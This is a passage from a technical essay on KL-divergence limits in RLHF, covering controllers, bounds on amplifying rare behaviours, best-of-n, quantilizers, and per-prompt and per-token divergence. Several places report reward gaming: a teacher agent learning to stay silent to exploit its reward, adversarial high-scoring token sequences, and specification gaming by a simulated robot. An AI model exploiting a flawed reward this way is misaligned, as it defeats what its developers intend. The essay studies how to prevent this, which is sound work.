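A low fixed β also turns small gaps into strong preferences. At 0.02, the 55% majority above would multiply the odds of A by about 23,000. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each answer expressed one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, to favour one side. The favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, and the models became worse at arguing or choosing the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. In the runs that used RLHF or direct preference optimization, a related method without a separate reward model, this decline was greater when the penalty was weaker, after the same number of training steps.

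Dierking and colleagues tested different fixed values of the penalty coefficient β, not a controller, so their results apply here only indirectly. They are still relevant because a controller automatically weakens the penalty when reward differences are small, whereas a developer using a fixed β would have to choose to weaken it.

Normalizing the rewards can have the same effect without a controller. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 over the whole dataset, rescaling them to variance 1 multiplies them by a hundred, and a fixed β of 0.15 then gives a divergence of 22 nats instead of 0.002. A fixed coefficient keeps small score differences from moving the policy far only if the scores keep their original scale.

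Wang and colleagues propose an alternative. They assume that the true rewards may differ from the learned ones by up to a budget δ, and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the loss relative to the best policy for the true rewards. Since δ is in units of reward, score gaps that are small compared with δ have little influence on the policy. As δ grows, the policy approaches equal probability for every response.

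### When the target is out of reach

The argument that one coefficient fits each D left open whether one exists, and for some D none does. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the reference model passes 30% of the time. Tilting raises the pass rate but leaves the relative probabilities of the passing responses unchanged. As β goes to zero, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to passing responses. In that limit, each passing response is 1/0.3 times as probable as under the reference model, so the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats, and no tilted policy has a larger one.

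Most of the improvement comes before the divergence reaches its maximum. A divergence of one nat, at a β of about 0.25, gives a pass rate of 96%. No β produces a divergence of 6 nats. Yang and colleagues define their exponent by requiring the KL to equal the target exactly, so their formula has no solution for that target.

The dual shows when this happens in general. Suppose the reward has a maximum, and let κ be the probability that the reference model produces a response with that maximum reward. For very small β, the dual function is close to

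r_max + β·(D + log κ)

If D + log κ is zero or more, the function does not decrease as β increases from zero, and because it is convex, its minimum is at β = 0. Hu and Hong prove that the multiplier is zero exactly when this condition holds. The condition is equivalent to κ ≥ e^(−D), so the tilted policy cannot reach a target of 6 nats if at least 1 in 403 reference responses earns the maximum.

Automatic pass/fail checks, such as running a program's tests, easily meet this condition. Learned reward models rarely do, because they give almost every response a slightly different score and the single best response is extremely unlikely. If the best continuation has 24 tokens and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.1, the ceiling is 55 nats.

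Saturation also limits attempts to calculate β(D) in advance. Hu and Hong suggest replacing the expectation in the dual with an average over N samples, which would let a developer estimate β(D) from reference responses and do without a controller. But the top-scoring response has a weight of at least 1/N, so the estimate is zero whenever D is at least ln N. At 6 nats, a sample of 403 or fewer gives zero whatever the true value. A reliable estimate needs far more samples, because the responses that most affect it are rare. If scores are normally distributed, about 160,000 reference samples carry as much information at 6 nats as one sample from the tilted policy. Ziegler and colleagues did use sampling to estimate the best reward attainable at each divergence, but with a small model and a sentiment classifier as the reward.

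In the pass/fail example with a target of 6 nats, the constraint only caps the divergence, and many policies share the maximum reward. One is the restricted reference model, at 1.2 nats. Another always gives the same passing response, which the reference model produces once in 400 samples. This policy has lost all the variety of the original, but the constraint permits it because its divergence is 5.99 nats. A small fixed β would favour the restricted reference model, because it has the lowest KL of all policies that always pass.

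Under the controller, that preference fades. If KL stays near 1.2, β keeps falling at its maximum rate, and halfway through a run of 1,950 updates it has shrunk by a factor of about 360 million. The penalty is then too small to favor one policy that always passes over another, so the policy can drift among them. If the drift takes KL above 6, β begins to rise again, but even at its maximum rate it can't quite return to its initial value in the second half of the run.

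## How far a divergence target limits the amplification of a behaviour

The range bound on amplification depends on β, which a developer who fixes D does not know in advance. The target limits how often a behaviour can occur after training, but not the factor by which its frequency can increase. Both claims are easiest to prove for a single prompt on which the policy is D nats from the reference model.

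### Amplification under the tilted policy

The tilted policy's log ratio for a response is r(y)/β − log Z. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this is the KL divergence, which equals D when β is β(D). If r̄ is the policy's mean reward, then D = r̄/β(D) − log Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z:

log( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) = D + (r(y) − r̄)/β(D)

The policy therefore amplifies a response of average reward by exactly e^D, which is 403 for a target of 6 nats. It amplifies responses with higher reward more, by another factor of e for each additional β(D) of reward. The factor e^D is the geometric mean of the amplification over the policy's samples, not a ceiling on it.

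Suppose scores under the reference model are normally distributed and the divergence target D is 6. The KL coefficient β(D) is then 0.29 standard deviations, and the policy's mean score r̄ is 3.46 standard deviations above the reference mean. For a response 5 standard deviations above the reference mean, the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model is 6 + 1.54/0.289, or 11.3, so the policy makes it about 82,000 times as likely. A response at 8 standard deviations becomes 2.7 billion times as likely. A response at 1.73 standard deviations keeps its original probability, and one at the reference mean becomes 403 times rarer.

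The range bound still holds, with an exponent of (r_max − r_min)/β(D). Because β(D) scales with the rewards, the exponent no longer depends on their units, but it is still unbounded if the scores are. Even for bounded scores, the bound can be very loose. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve cut off at 5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. At 6 nats, the range bound allows amplification by a factor of about 5 × 10^15, while the true maximum, given by the identity, is exp(D + (r_max − r̄)/β(D)), or about 110,000.

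### A limit on how often a behaviour can occur

A developer usually cares about a class of responses, such as those that contain an insult, more than about any single string. Let p be the class's total probability under the reference model and q its probability after training. The probability of a response in the class is the probability of the class times the probability of that response within the class. Its log ratio is therefore ln(q/p) plus a log ratio within the class. The same holds outside the class, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over the policy's samples gives

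KL(π‖π_ref) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·K_in + (1−q)·K_out

K_in is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions within the class, and K_out is the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative. If the whole divergence is at most D, then

q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ D

This limit follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that replacing outcomes with coarser labels (here "in the class" and "not in the class") never increases a KL divergence. The proof doesn't depend on the reward or the training algorithm, so the limit holds for every policy within the target.

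A simpler bound follows. The left side equals q·ln(1/p) + (1−q)·ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q), where h(q) = −q·ln q − (1−q)·ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative, and h(q) is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. So q·ln(1/p) − ln 2 ≤ D, and

q ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

The table gives the largest q that the exact inequality permits at 6 nats.

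| Probability under the reference model (p) | Highest possible probability after training (q) | Amplification (q/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1 | 400 |
| 10^−3 | 0.91 | 910 |
| 10^−6 | 0.48 | 480,000 |
| 10^−12 | 0.24 | 240 billion |

The simpler formula gives 0.97, 0.48 and 0.24 for the last three rows. A behaviour can become certain if its reference probability p is at least e^(−6), or 1 in 403. For rarer behaviours, the final frequency has a limit below 1, but the ratio of final frequency to p grows without bound as p shrinks. The limit falls only logarithmically with p, so a behaviour that is a million times rarer in the reference model can still have a limit half as high.

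Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their reference model, Llama 2-chat, or roughly 1 in 10^582. They calculated that a policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the reference model would be only 13.35 nats away from it. By the class inequality, a target of 6 nats would permit the sequence about once in 220 responses. Kwa and colleagues note that the sequence's reward was too low to justify the divergence it requires, so a policy trained on that reward model could gain more reward by diverging in other ways.

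### When the worst case occurs

The figures in the table are worst cases. A policy reaches them only if K_in and K_out are both zero, which means it scales up the probability of every response in the class by one factor and scales down the probability of every other response by another. The tilted policy does this when the reward gives one score to every response in the class and a single lower score to all other responses.

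The size of the gap between the two scores does not affect amplification at a fixed D, because β(D) shrinks in proportion to the gap. Passing the reward through a sigmoid therefore does not restore a cap on amplification at a fixed D, although it does restore a finite range bound at a fixed β.

Real scores vary for many reasons, so most of the policy's divergence comes from differences unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of 10^−6 and always scores 5 standard deviations above the mean, while all other scores follow a bell curve. At a divergence of 6 nats, the tilted policy shows the behaviour about 7% of the time, compared with a worst case of 48%. If the behaviour scores only 2 standard deviations above the mean, its frequency rises to about 2.5 in a million.

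Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ran an experiment in which a behaviour became nearly dominant within a fixed divergence budget. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral generated the student's lines and also served as the reference model. They first tried a constant penalty coefficient, but it had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and raising it kept the agent from learning at all. So they designed a network that cannot exceed a given total KL divergence over the conversation.

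With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and mutual silence was a simple pattern to continue. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the reference model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85%. The experiment was small, with seven runs and one opening transcript, and Cohen and colleagues dropped one of the runs because the agent had learned too little.

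The class inequality allows this result. At 20 nats, any behaviour that the reference model shows at least once in 485 million conversations can become certain. At 10 nats, the threshold is about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in even 1 in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data. They infer that the reference model is more likely to behave this way than the people it imitates. The inference is strict only if the tuned model shows the behaviour in nearly every conversation. If it does so in half of them, a divergence of 10 nats is compatible with a reference probability as low as 1 in 1.9 billion.

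Their theoretical argument for the same conclusion concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator acts. In an unfamiliar situation, it can't rule out behaviours the demonstrator would never choose, and it gives the simple ones the most weight. Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, but the argument still matters for any use of the class inequality. Its p is the reference model's own probability, which nobody can measure by counting samples if it is far below one in a billion. An estimate of p based on how people behave may be much too low.

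Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it, and requests help from a person with the remaining probability. A KL limit measured from this model is at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator, as long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such a model.

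### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling can make a response, or a class of responses, at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. It can return a response y only if y is among the n draws from the reference model, and the chance of this is at most n·π_ref(y). This limit holds however high the response scores.

The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula. Rank all responses by score, and let u be the fraction of reference samples that score lower than a given response. If no scores tie and every response is individually rare, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference model. The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n·u^(n−1), and this is also the response's amplification. The logarithm, ln n + (n−1)·ln u, has to be averaged over the returned responses. Since ln u averages −1/n there,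 the result is

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. With two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. They also showed that the formula is accurate when every response has a probability far below 1/n². For n = 1,096 that is about 1 in 1.2 million, and most long responses are much rarer. The formula is less reliable for prompts with short, predictable answers. When they tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula clearly overstated the divergence at n of about 20. Mroueh extended the upper bound to rewards that can give several responses the same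 score.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,096 has a divergence of about 6 nats from the reference model. It can raise a behaviour with a reference probability of 10^−6 to at most 0.0011, while an arbitrary policy at the same divergence can raise it to 0.48. For a reference probability of 10^−12, the limits are about 10^−9 for best-of-n and 0.24 for an arbitrary policy. Best-of-n loses this advantage for more common behaviours. At a reference probability of 0.0025, best-of-1,096 can still return the behaviour 94% of the time.

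*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the reference model. The exponential tilt applies only to the sampled responses, so no score can raise a response's probability more than n times, the same cap as in ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues find that the softer choice reduces the harm from optimizing an inaccurate reward model.

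### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule with this kind of cap, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If the reference model is the trusted distribution and the top fraction is 1/M, the rule makes every response in that fraction M times as likely and never produces the others. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the cap of M holds in general, including when a response straddles the cutoff.

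Every response a quantilizer produces has the same log ratio, ln M, so the quantilizer's divergence is also ln M. At 6 nats, M is 403. No policy at 6 nats can have a lower maximum ratio, because the largest log ratio is never below the average, which is the divergence. The quantilizer also earns the highest mean reward of any policy whose ratios never exceed M. Reward under that cap is highest when a policy gives the best response M times its reference probability, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is how a quantilizer assigns them.

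The table compares three policies at 6 nats for bell-curve scores, using calculated values.

| Policy | Rise in mean score (standard deviations) | Arithmetic mean of amplification | Largest amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 1/403 | 3.11 | 403 | 403 |
| Best-of-1,096 | 3.27 | 548 | 1,096 |
| Tilted policy | 3.46 | 163,000 | no limit |

For these scores, the cap reduces reward only slightly. The quantilizer's gain is about 10% smaller than the tilted policy's, and best-of-n's is less than 6% smaller. The loss is larger when the scores have an exponential upper tail. The quantilizer then gains 6.00 standard deviations, best-of-n gains 6.58, and the tilted policy gains 8.22. Much of the tilted policy's extra reward in this case comes from the rare, high-scoring responses that a cap would hold back.

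The quantilizer's cap also limits harm that the reward doesn't measure, provided the harm of a response is never negative. If no response becomes more than M times as likely, the average harm cannot rise by more than a factor of M. According to MIRI's account, Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm as following the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. A KL target gives no comparable guarantee when harm can be arbitrarily large. If harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the class inequality still applies, with p and q as the average harm before and after training.

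Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the hidden quantity being a cost. If it can also be a large benefit, the trusted distribution may look acceptable only because good and bad effects cancel out, and ranking by reward may keep the bad ones and discard the good. In that case only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control and video-game tasks with flawed rewards, and they did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize those rewards. A quantilizer with a top fraction of 1% did much better than plain imitation of human demonstrations on one task, in which a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward rather than for moving. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The trained networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the experiments test the general idea more than the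 theorem.

Both sampling rules generate many responses for each one they return. Best-of-1,096 generates 1,096, and a quantilizer that samples until a response passes the score threshold needs 403 on average at 6 nats. Beirami and colleagues, who call the quantilizer's procedure rewind-and-repeat, found that best-of-n wins more comparisons against the reference model at a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises reward more for a given amount of computation. A policy trained with a KL controller needs only one sample. Developers can avoid the repeated sampling by training a network to imitate best-of-n, but the imitation will be inexact, so the cap of n is no longer guaranteed.

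### Divergences that limit large ratios

Training can also penalize or limit a measure that is more sensitive to large ratios than KL is. The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures. For an order α above 1,

D_α(π‖π_ref) = ln( E_π[ (π/π_ref)^(α−1) ] )/(α−1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the amplification over the policy's samples. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest amplification. Mroueh gives a bound on this divergence for best-of-n at every order. For n = 1,096, the bound rises only from 6.0 nats at order 1 to 6.3 at order 2 and 7.0 at infinity. The divergence of the bell-curve tilted policy is 6 nats at order 1 and 12 at order 2, and it has no finite value at infinity.

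A limit on the arithmetic mean gives stronger protection to rare behaviours. If a class goes from p to q, its members have an average amplification of at least q/p, and they make up a share q of the policy's samples. They therefore contribute at least q²/p to the overall mean. If the mean may not exceed C, then

q ≤ √(p·C)

With C = 403, a behaviour that has probability 10^−6 under the reference model can reach 2%, and one that has probability 10^−12 can reach 0.002%. Making a behaviour a hundred times rarer in the reference model therefore lowers this limit tenfold, whereas it would lower the limit a hundredfold if every ratio q/p were capped at M, so that q ≤ M·p.

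*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) places both kinds of limit in a more general theory. An f-divergence averages some convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference model's samples. For KL, f(x) is x·ln x. For the chi-squared divergence, f(x) is (x − 1)², and the divergence equals the arithmetic mean of the amplification minus 1. Limiting any such divergence limits the share of the policy's samples whose ratio exceeds a threshold M, and a faster-growing f gives a tighter limit. For a KL divergence of D nats, a short calculation gives a share of at most (D + 1/e)/ln M. At 6 nats, up to 46% of the policy's responses could be at least a million times as likely as under the reference model.

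*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies intermediate divergences built from functions such as x·(ln(x + A))^(1/θ), where A is a constant. When θ is below 1, these functions grow slightly faster than KL's. The paper proves that if the Rényi divergence of some order above 1 is finite, these divergences are finite too.

Some measures limit the amplification of rare behaviours less than KL does. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any class of outputs. A limit of 0.1 on this distance allows any behaviour to gain up to 10 percentage points, even if the reference model could never produce it. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only actions with the highest possible value for the reward become more likely. They regard KL as safer, partly because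 a finite KL divergence rules out any behaviour that the reference model could never produce.

The arithmetic mean of the amplification also limits how far reward-model errors can grow. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's root-mean-square error, ε, on samples from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on a policy's own samples is at most √C·ε, where C is that policy's mean amplification. For the three policies in the table, √C is 20, 23 and 403. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because for any method there is a problem on which it falls at least √C·ε/4 short of a comparison policy with mean amplification of at most C.

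They also show that a cap on the ratio does not by itself prevent over-optimization. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n first improved accuracy and then reduced it as n grew, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Their alternative penalizes the chi-squared divergence. Above a cutoff, this makes the best ratio rise linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so an extra point of reward adds to a response's amplification rather than multiplying it. Accuracy under this method did not fall as the number of samples grew.

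A developer could also start from a tilted policy and cap its ratios afterwards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does this by reducing every ratio above M to M and spreading the removed probability over responses that are still below the cap. The total variation distance between the old and new policies equals the probability removed. For the bell-curve policy at 6 nats, a cap of 82,000 moves just under 4% of the probability, and a cap of 1,096 moves 29%. Rejection sampling can enforce the cap exactly by drawing responses from the reference model and accepting each with a probability proportional to its capped ratio. This takes M draws on average for each accepted response, so a higher cap changes the policy less but requires more draws.

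An easier precaution is to look at the individual log ratios that the controller averages. If training raises the probability of one response from 10^−12 to 1%, that response adds only 0.23 nats to the mean, too little for a controller with a target of 6 to correct strongly. But the response appears about ten times in a batch of 1,024, each time with a log ratio of 23. In the bell-curve case, log ratios have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.46, so 23 would stand out clearly.

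## How an average target is divided among prompts and tokens

The limits on amplification described so far apply to a single prompt, but a batch contains hundreds. The controller averages the log ratios across these prompts and sets one β for all of them. The policy can therefore diverge from the reference model by much more than D nats on some prompts while hardly moving on others.

### One coefficient for all prompts

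Write KL_x for the policy's divergence on prompt x. The constrained problem that matches the controller is

maximize E_x[ E_π[r] ] subject to E_x[ KL_x ] ≤ D

With β as the multiplier, the objective is the average over prompts of E_π[r] − β·KL_x. Each prompt's term depends only on the answers to that prompt, so the best policy maximizes each term separately. The solution is the tilted policy on each prompt, with the same β for every prompt.

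Using the same β for every prompt gives the highest average reward for a given average divergence, because β is the reward added by the last nat of divergence on each prompt. If the last nat added 0.5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, equally common prompt, moving a little divergence from the second to the first would raise the average reward without changing the average KL.

If the scores on prompt x follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_x, the tilted policy's divergence there is σ_x²/(2β²). Setting the average equal to D gives

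β = √( E[σ_x²]/(2D) ) and KL_x = D·σ_x²/E[σ_x²]

Each prompt's share of the divergence is proportional to the variance of its scores. If the standard deviation σ is 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 2 on the other 10%, the average variance is 0.625, and an average target of 6 nats gives a β of about 0.23. The table compares this solution with one that limits each prompt to 6 nats separately.

| Prompts | KL with a shared β | Rise in mean score | KL with separate limits | Rise in mean score |
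|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% with σ = 0.5 | 2.4 nats | 1.10 | 6 nats | 1.73 |
| 10% with σ = 2 | 38.4 nats | 17.5 | 6 nats | 6.93 |
| All | 6 nats | 2.74 | 6 nats | 2.25 |

With a shared β, a tenth of the prompts account for 64% of the total divergence. On those prompts, the policy makes a response of average reward e^38.4 (about 5 × 10^16) times as likely as the reference model does, compared with 11 times on the other prompts.

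An advantage of this division is that nearly equal scores on one prompt do not drive β down, as they would if the controller worked on that prompt alone, because the other prompts determine β. A prompt with σ = 0.01 in the example above would receive about 0.001 nats. Nearly equal scores drive β down only if they occur on every prompt.

However, a large variance in reward does not always justify a large divergence. When labellers always agree on which response is better, the size of the gap in scores is partly arbitrary, so the prompts with the clearest comparisons may receive the most divergence. The division among prompts can also change during a run. When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random output layer. Their normalization keeps the overall variance at 1, but each prompt's share of it can still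 change.

When some prompts have a maximum divergence below the average target, the others must exceed the target to compensate. Suppose half the prompts have pass/fail rewards and a 30% pass rate, so no tilted policy can diverge from the reference by more than 1.2 nats on them. For the average to reach 6 nats, the policy must diverge by at least 10.8 nats on the other half.

An uneven division also makes the measured KL noisier. In the two-group example, the number of responses from the high-variance group in a batch of 128 averages about 13, with a standard deviation of 3.4, and each additional response from that group raises the measurement by 0.28 nats. The sampling error of the batch average is about 1 nat, compared with 0.3 if the policy were 6 nats away on every prompt.

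### Behaviours confined to a few prompts

Both models receive the same prompts, so the KL between their distributions over prompt–response pairs equals the average of KL_x over prompts. The class-probability bound therefore still holds if p and q are frequencies over all prompts.

The bound still allows the behaviour to be concentrated in a small share of prompts. A group that makes up a fraction m of prompts contributes m times its own average divergence to the total, so its average can be as high as D/m. At a target of 6 nats, a group with 10% of prompts can average up to 60 nats, and a group with 1% up to 600. A behaviour can become certain on every prompt in the smaller group if its reference probability there is at least e^(−600), or about 3 × 10^−261, and hardly any text of moderate length is that unlikely.

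A group receives the full D/m only if the policy matches the reference model on all other prompts. The tilted policy comes close to this when one group's scores vary far more than those of the other prompts. If σ on the 10% group were 10 instead of 2, that group would receive 58.7 nats per prompt and the others 0.15.

The measured average excludes prompts that never appear in training, so the target does not limit divergence on them. A developer can detect whether divergence is uneven across the training prompts by averaging the log ratios separately for each type of prompt.

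### From tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = Σ_t log( π(y_t | y_<t)/π_ref(y_t | y_<t) )

Here y_t is token t and y_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. Averaging over the policy's samples gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

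KL_x = Σ_t E_π[ KL_t ]

KL_t is the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, given the text the policy has written so far. If a policy chooses an unusual opening and then continues exactly as the reference model would, KL_t is positive only during the opening.

The 6-nat target in the 2019 style experiments applied to 24-token continuations, so it allowed an average of 0.25 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token response would have a divergence of 250 nats. A 6-nat target for that response would allow an average of 0.006 nats per token.

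If the reference model is evenly split between two next tokens, a divergence of 0.25 nats can move the split to 84% against 16%, while 0.006 nats can move it only to about 55% against 45%. But a policy with a low average divergence per token can still differ greatly from the reference model at one token. An average of 0.006 nats over a 1,000-token response adds up to 6 nats. The policy could use all 6 on the first token, by always choosing an opening that the reference model uses once in 403 responses, and then follow the reference model for the remaining 999 tokens.

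The class-probability bound depends on the response's total divergence. At 250 nats, a behaviour can become certain if its reference probability is at least 1 in 4 × 10^108. A constant rate per token therefore gives practically no protection for long responses, because the total grows with length. A constant total gives the same protection at every length but leaves less room to change the style of a long text, because stylistic differences are spread over many words.

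With a shared β and a penalty summed over tokens, the length of a response affects its divergence only through its scores. If long and short responses have equally variable scores, their total divergence is the same. If a score is instead the sum of independent contributions from each token, its variance grows in proportion to length. The total divergence then grows in the same proportion, so the divergence per token stays constant.

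### Sums, averages and library defaults

Every continuation in the style experiments had the same length, so a target of 6 nats summed over tokens was equivalent to a target of 0.25 nats per token. When responses vary in length, the two conventions are no longer equivalent. Software libraries that include the controller use both, with very different default targets.

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation gives the settings for version 0.11.4 of TRL, the company's reinforcement-learning library. *Config Explanation* lists the defaults for verl, a library whose code carries a ByteDance copyright. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* lists the defaults for Trinity-RFT.

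| Library | Controller on by default | Initial β | Default target | Default horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.11.4 | Yes | 0.2 | 6 | 10,000 |
| verl | No | 0.005 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Trinity-RFT | No | 0.001 | None | None |

verl's explanatory text gives the initial β as 0.001, but its sample configuration uses 0.005. By default, verl omits the penalty that its controller would adjust. TRL's default batch has 128 responses, so β can change by at most 0.26% per update.

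TRL's target is 6, the same as in the 2019 experiments. The page for a later version of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes the penalty as β times the per-token KL summed over the response, which suggests that 6 is also a total for the response. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping KL between 0 and 10. If this range refers to a total, 10 nats averages 0.42 per token over a 24-token response and 0.01 over a 1,000-token response.

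The target of 0.1 in verl looks like an average per token. The controller's code would work with either an average or a total, because it uses whatever KL value the training loop supplies. But a total of 0.1 nats for the whole response would let the mean score rise by only 0.45 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve, while an average of 0.1 nats per token would allow 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. If a developer copied 0.1 into a controller that sums KL over tokens, the policy could hardly move.

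TorchRL, the PyTorch library whose version averages over tokens, requires users to set the target, initial β and horizon, according to its *AdaptiveKLController* documentation. OpenDILab's code requires the same settings. TorchRL's documentation describes the controller's inputs as KL values, but the source code takes their mean, reverses its sign and divides by β, which recovers the KL from penalty terms of the form −β·KL. If a developer supplied ordinary positive KL values, this calculation would make them negative, and the controller would lower β at its maximum rate after every update.

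When the target is an average per token, longer responses can have a larger total divergence. Suppose the target is 0.1 nats per token, and a policy's answers grow from 100 to 200 tokens while their total divergence stays at 10 nats. The average falls to 0.05, so the controller lowers β until the total reaches 20 nats. The limit on the whole response therefore loosens if answers get longer during training, as they tend to when the reward model favours long answers.

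The penalty can follow a different convention from the controller's measurement. The table shows what happens when half the prompts need 50-token answers and half need 1,000-token answers, all with the same bell-curve spread of scores.

| Penalty in the objective | Controller's measurement and target | KL for 50 tokens | KL for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed over tokens | Sum, 6 nats | 6 nats | 6 nats |
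| Summed over tokens | Average per token, 0.1 nats | 9.5 nats | 9.5 nats |
| Averaged over tokens | Average per token, 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 190 nats |

In the second row, averaging the measurement changes the level of divergence but not how it is divided, because the penalty still weights every nat equally. In the third row, the penalty on an answer of T tokens is only β/T per nat. The ideal divergence is then proportional to T², so it is 400 times as large for an answer 20 times as long.

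### Coefficients for individual prompts and examples

A separate limit for each prompt would prevent this concentration, and the class-probability bound would then hold on every prompt. In the two-group example, this would require β = 0.14 on the low-variance prompts and 0.58 on the others, and the average gain in reward would be 18% smaller than with a shared β. Prompts whose responses have nearly equal scores would also receive the full 6 nats.

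Estimating KL for each prompt takes many samples, so one controller per category of prompt would be easier to run. A category with 10% of the prompts supplies only a tenth of each batch, so a controller that uses the released formula with the usual horizon would adjust that category's β ten times more slowly.

Some training methods rescale rewards separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the KL penalty is a separate term added afterwards, the effective coefficient on prompt x is β times the standard deviation of its scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the KL divergence on every prompt is then 1/(2β²) nats, however small the original score differences were. verl also supports a variant,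 Dr. GRPO, that omits the division by the standard deviation and so leaves the divergence unequal across prompts.

The adaptive controller in verl adjusts a penalty inside the reward. GRPO's normalization then divides the score and the penalty by the same number. This leaves the balance between them unchanged, so the ideal policy still has the same β on every prompt.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets the KL penalty coefficient β separately for each training example. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) uses one fixed β for all examples. DPO fits the policy directly to pairs of responses, one chosen by the labeller and one rejected. It rewrites the reward as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry probability.

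For each preference pair, ε-DPO estimates how the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would change if β were slightly different. It compares the current policy with two hypothetical ones, trained at β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε). If the log odds rise steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If they rise steadily as β increases, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. After each update, the average β used in the batch becomes the new starting β.

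Estimating the hypothetical policies requires no extra training. If π* is the tilted policy at β, the tilted policy at β/λ is proportional to

π_ref^(1−λ)·π*^λ

Lee and colleagues treat the current policy as π* and apply this formula approximately, token by token, by mixing the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. DPO already computes both sets of logits.

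The formula is exact for whole responses. For these, lowering β increases the log odds exactly when the policy favours the chosen response more strongly than the reference model does, which is also when DPO's implied reward ranks the pair correctly. Apart from the effects of the token-level approximation, ε-DPO therefore weakens the penalty on pairs that the implied reward ranks correctly and strengthens it on pairs that it ranks wrongly.

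This rule has no divergence target. With ε = 0.01, if the rule selects the lower coefficient for 70% of pairs and the higher one for 30%, the starting β falls by about 0.4% per update, regardless of how far the policy has moved. A developer who wants to limit amplification on each prompt would have to measure and limit the divergence separately.

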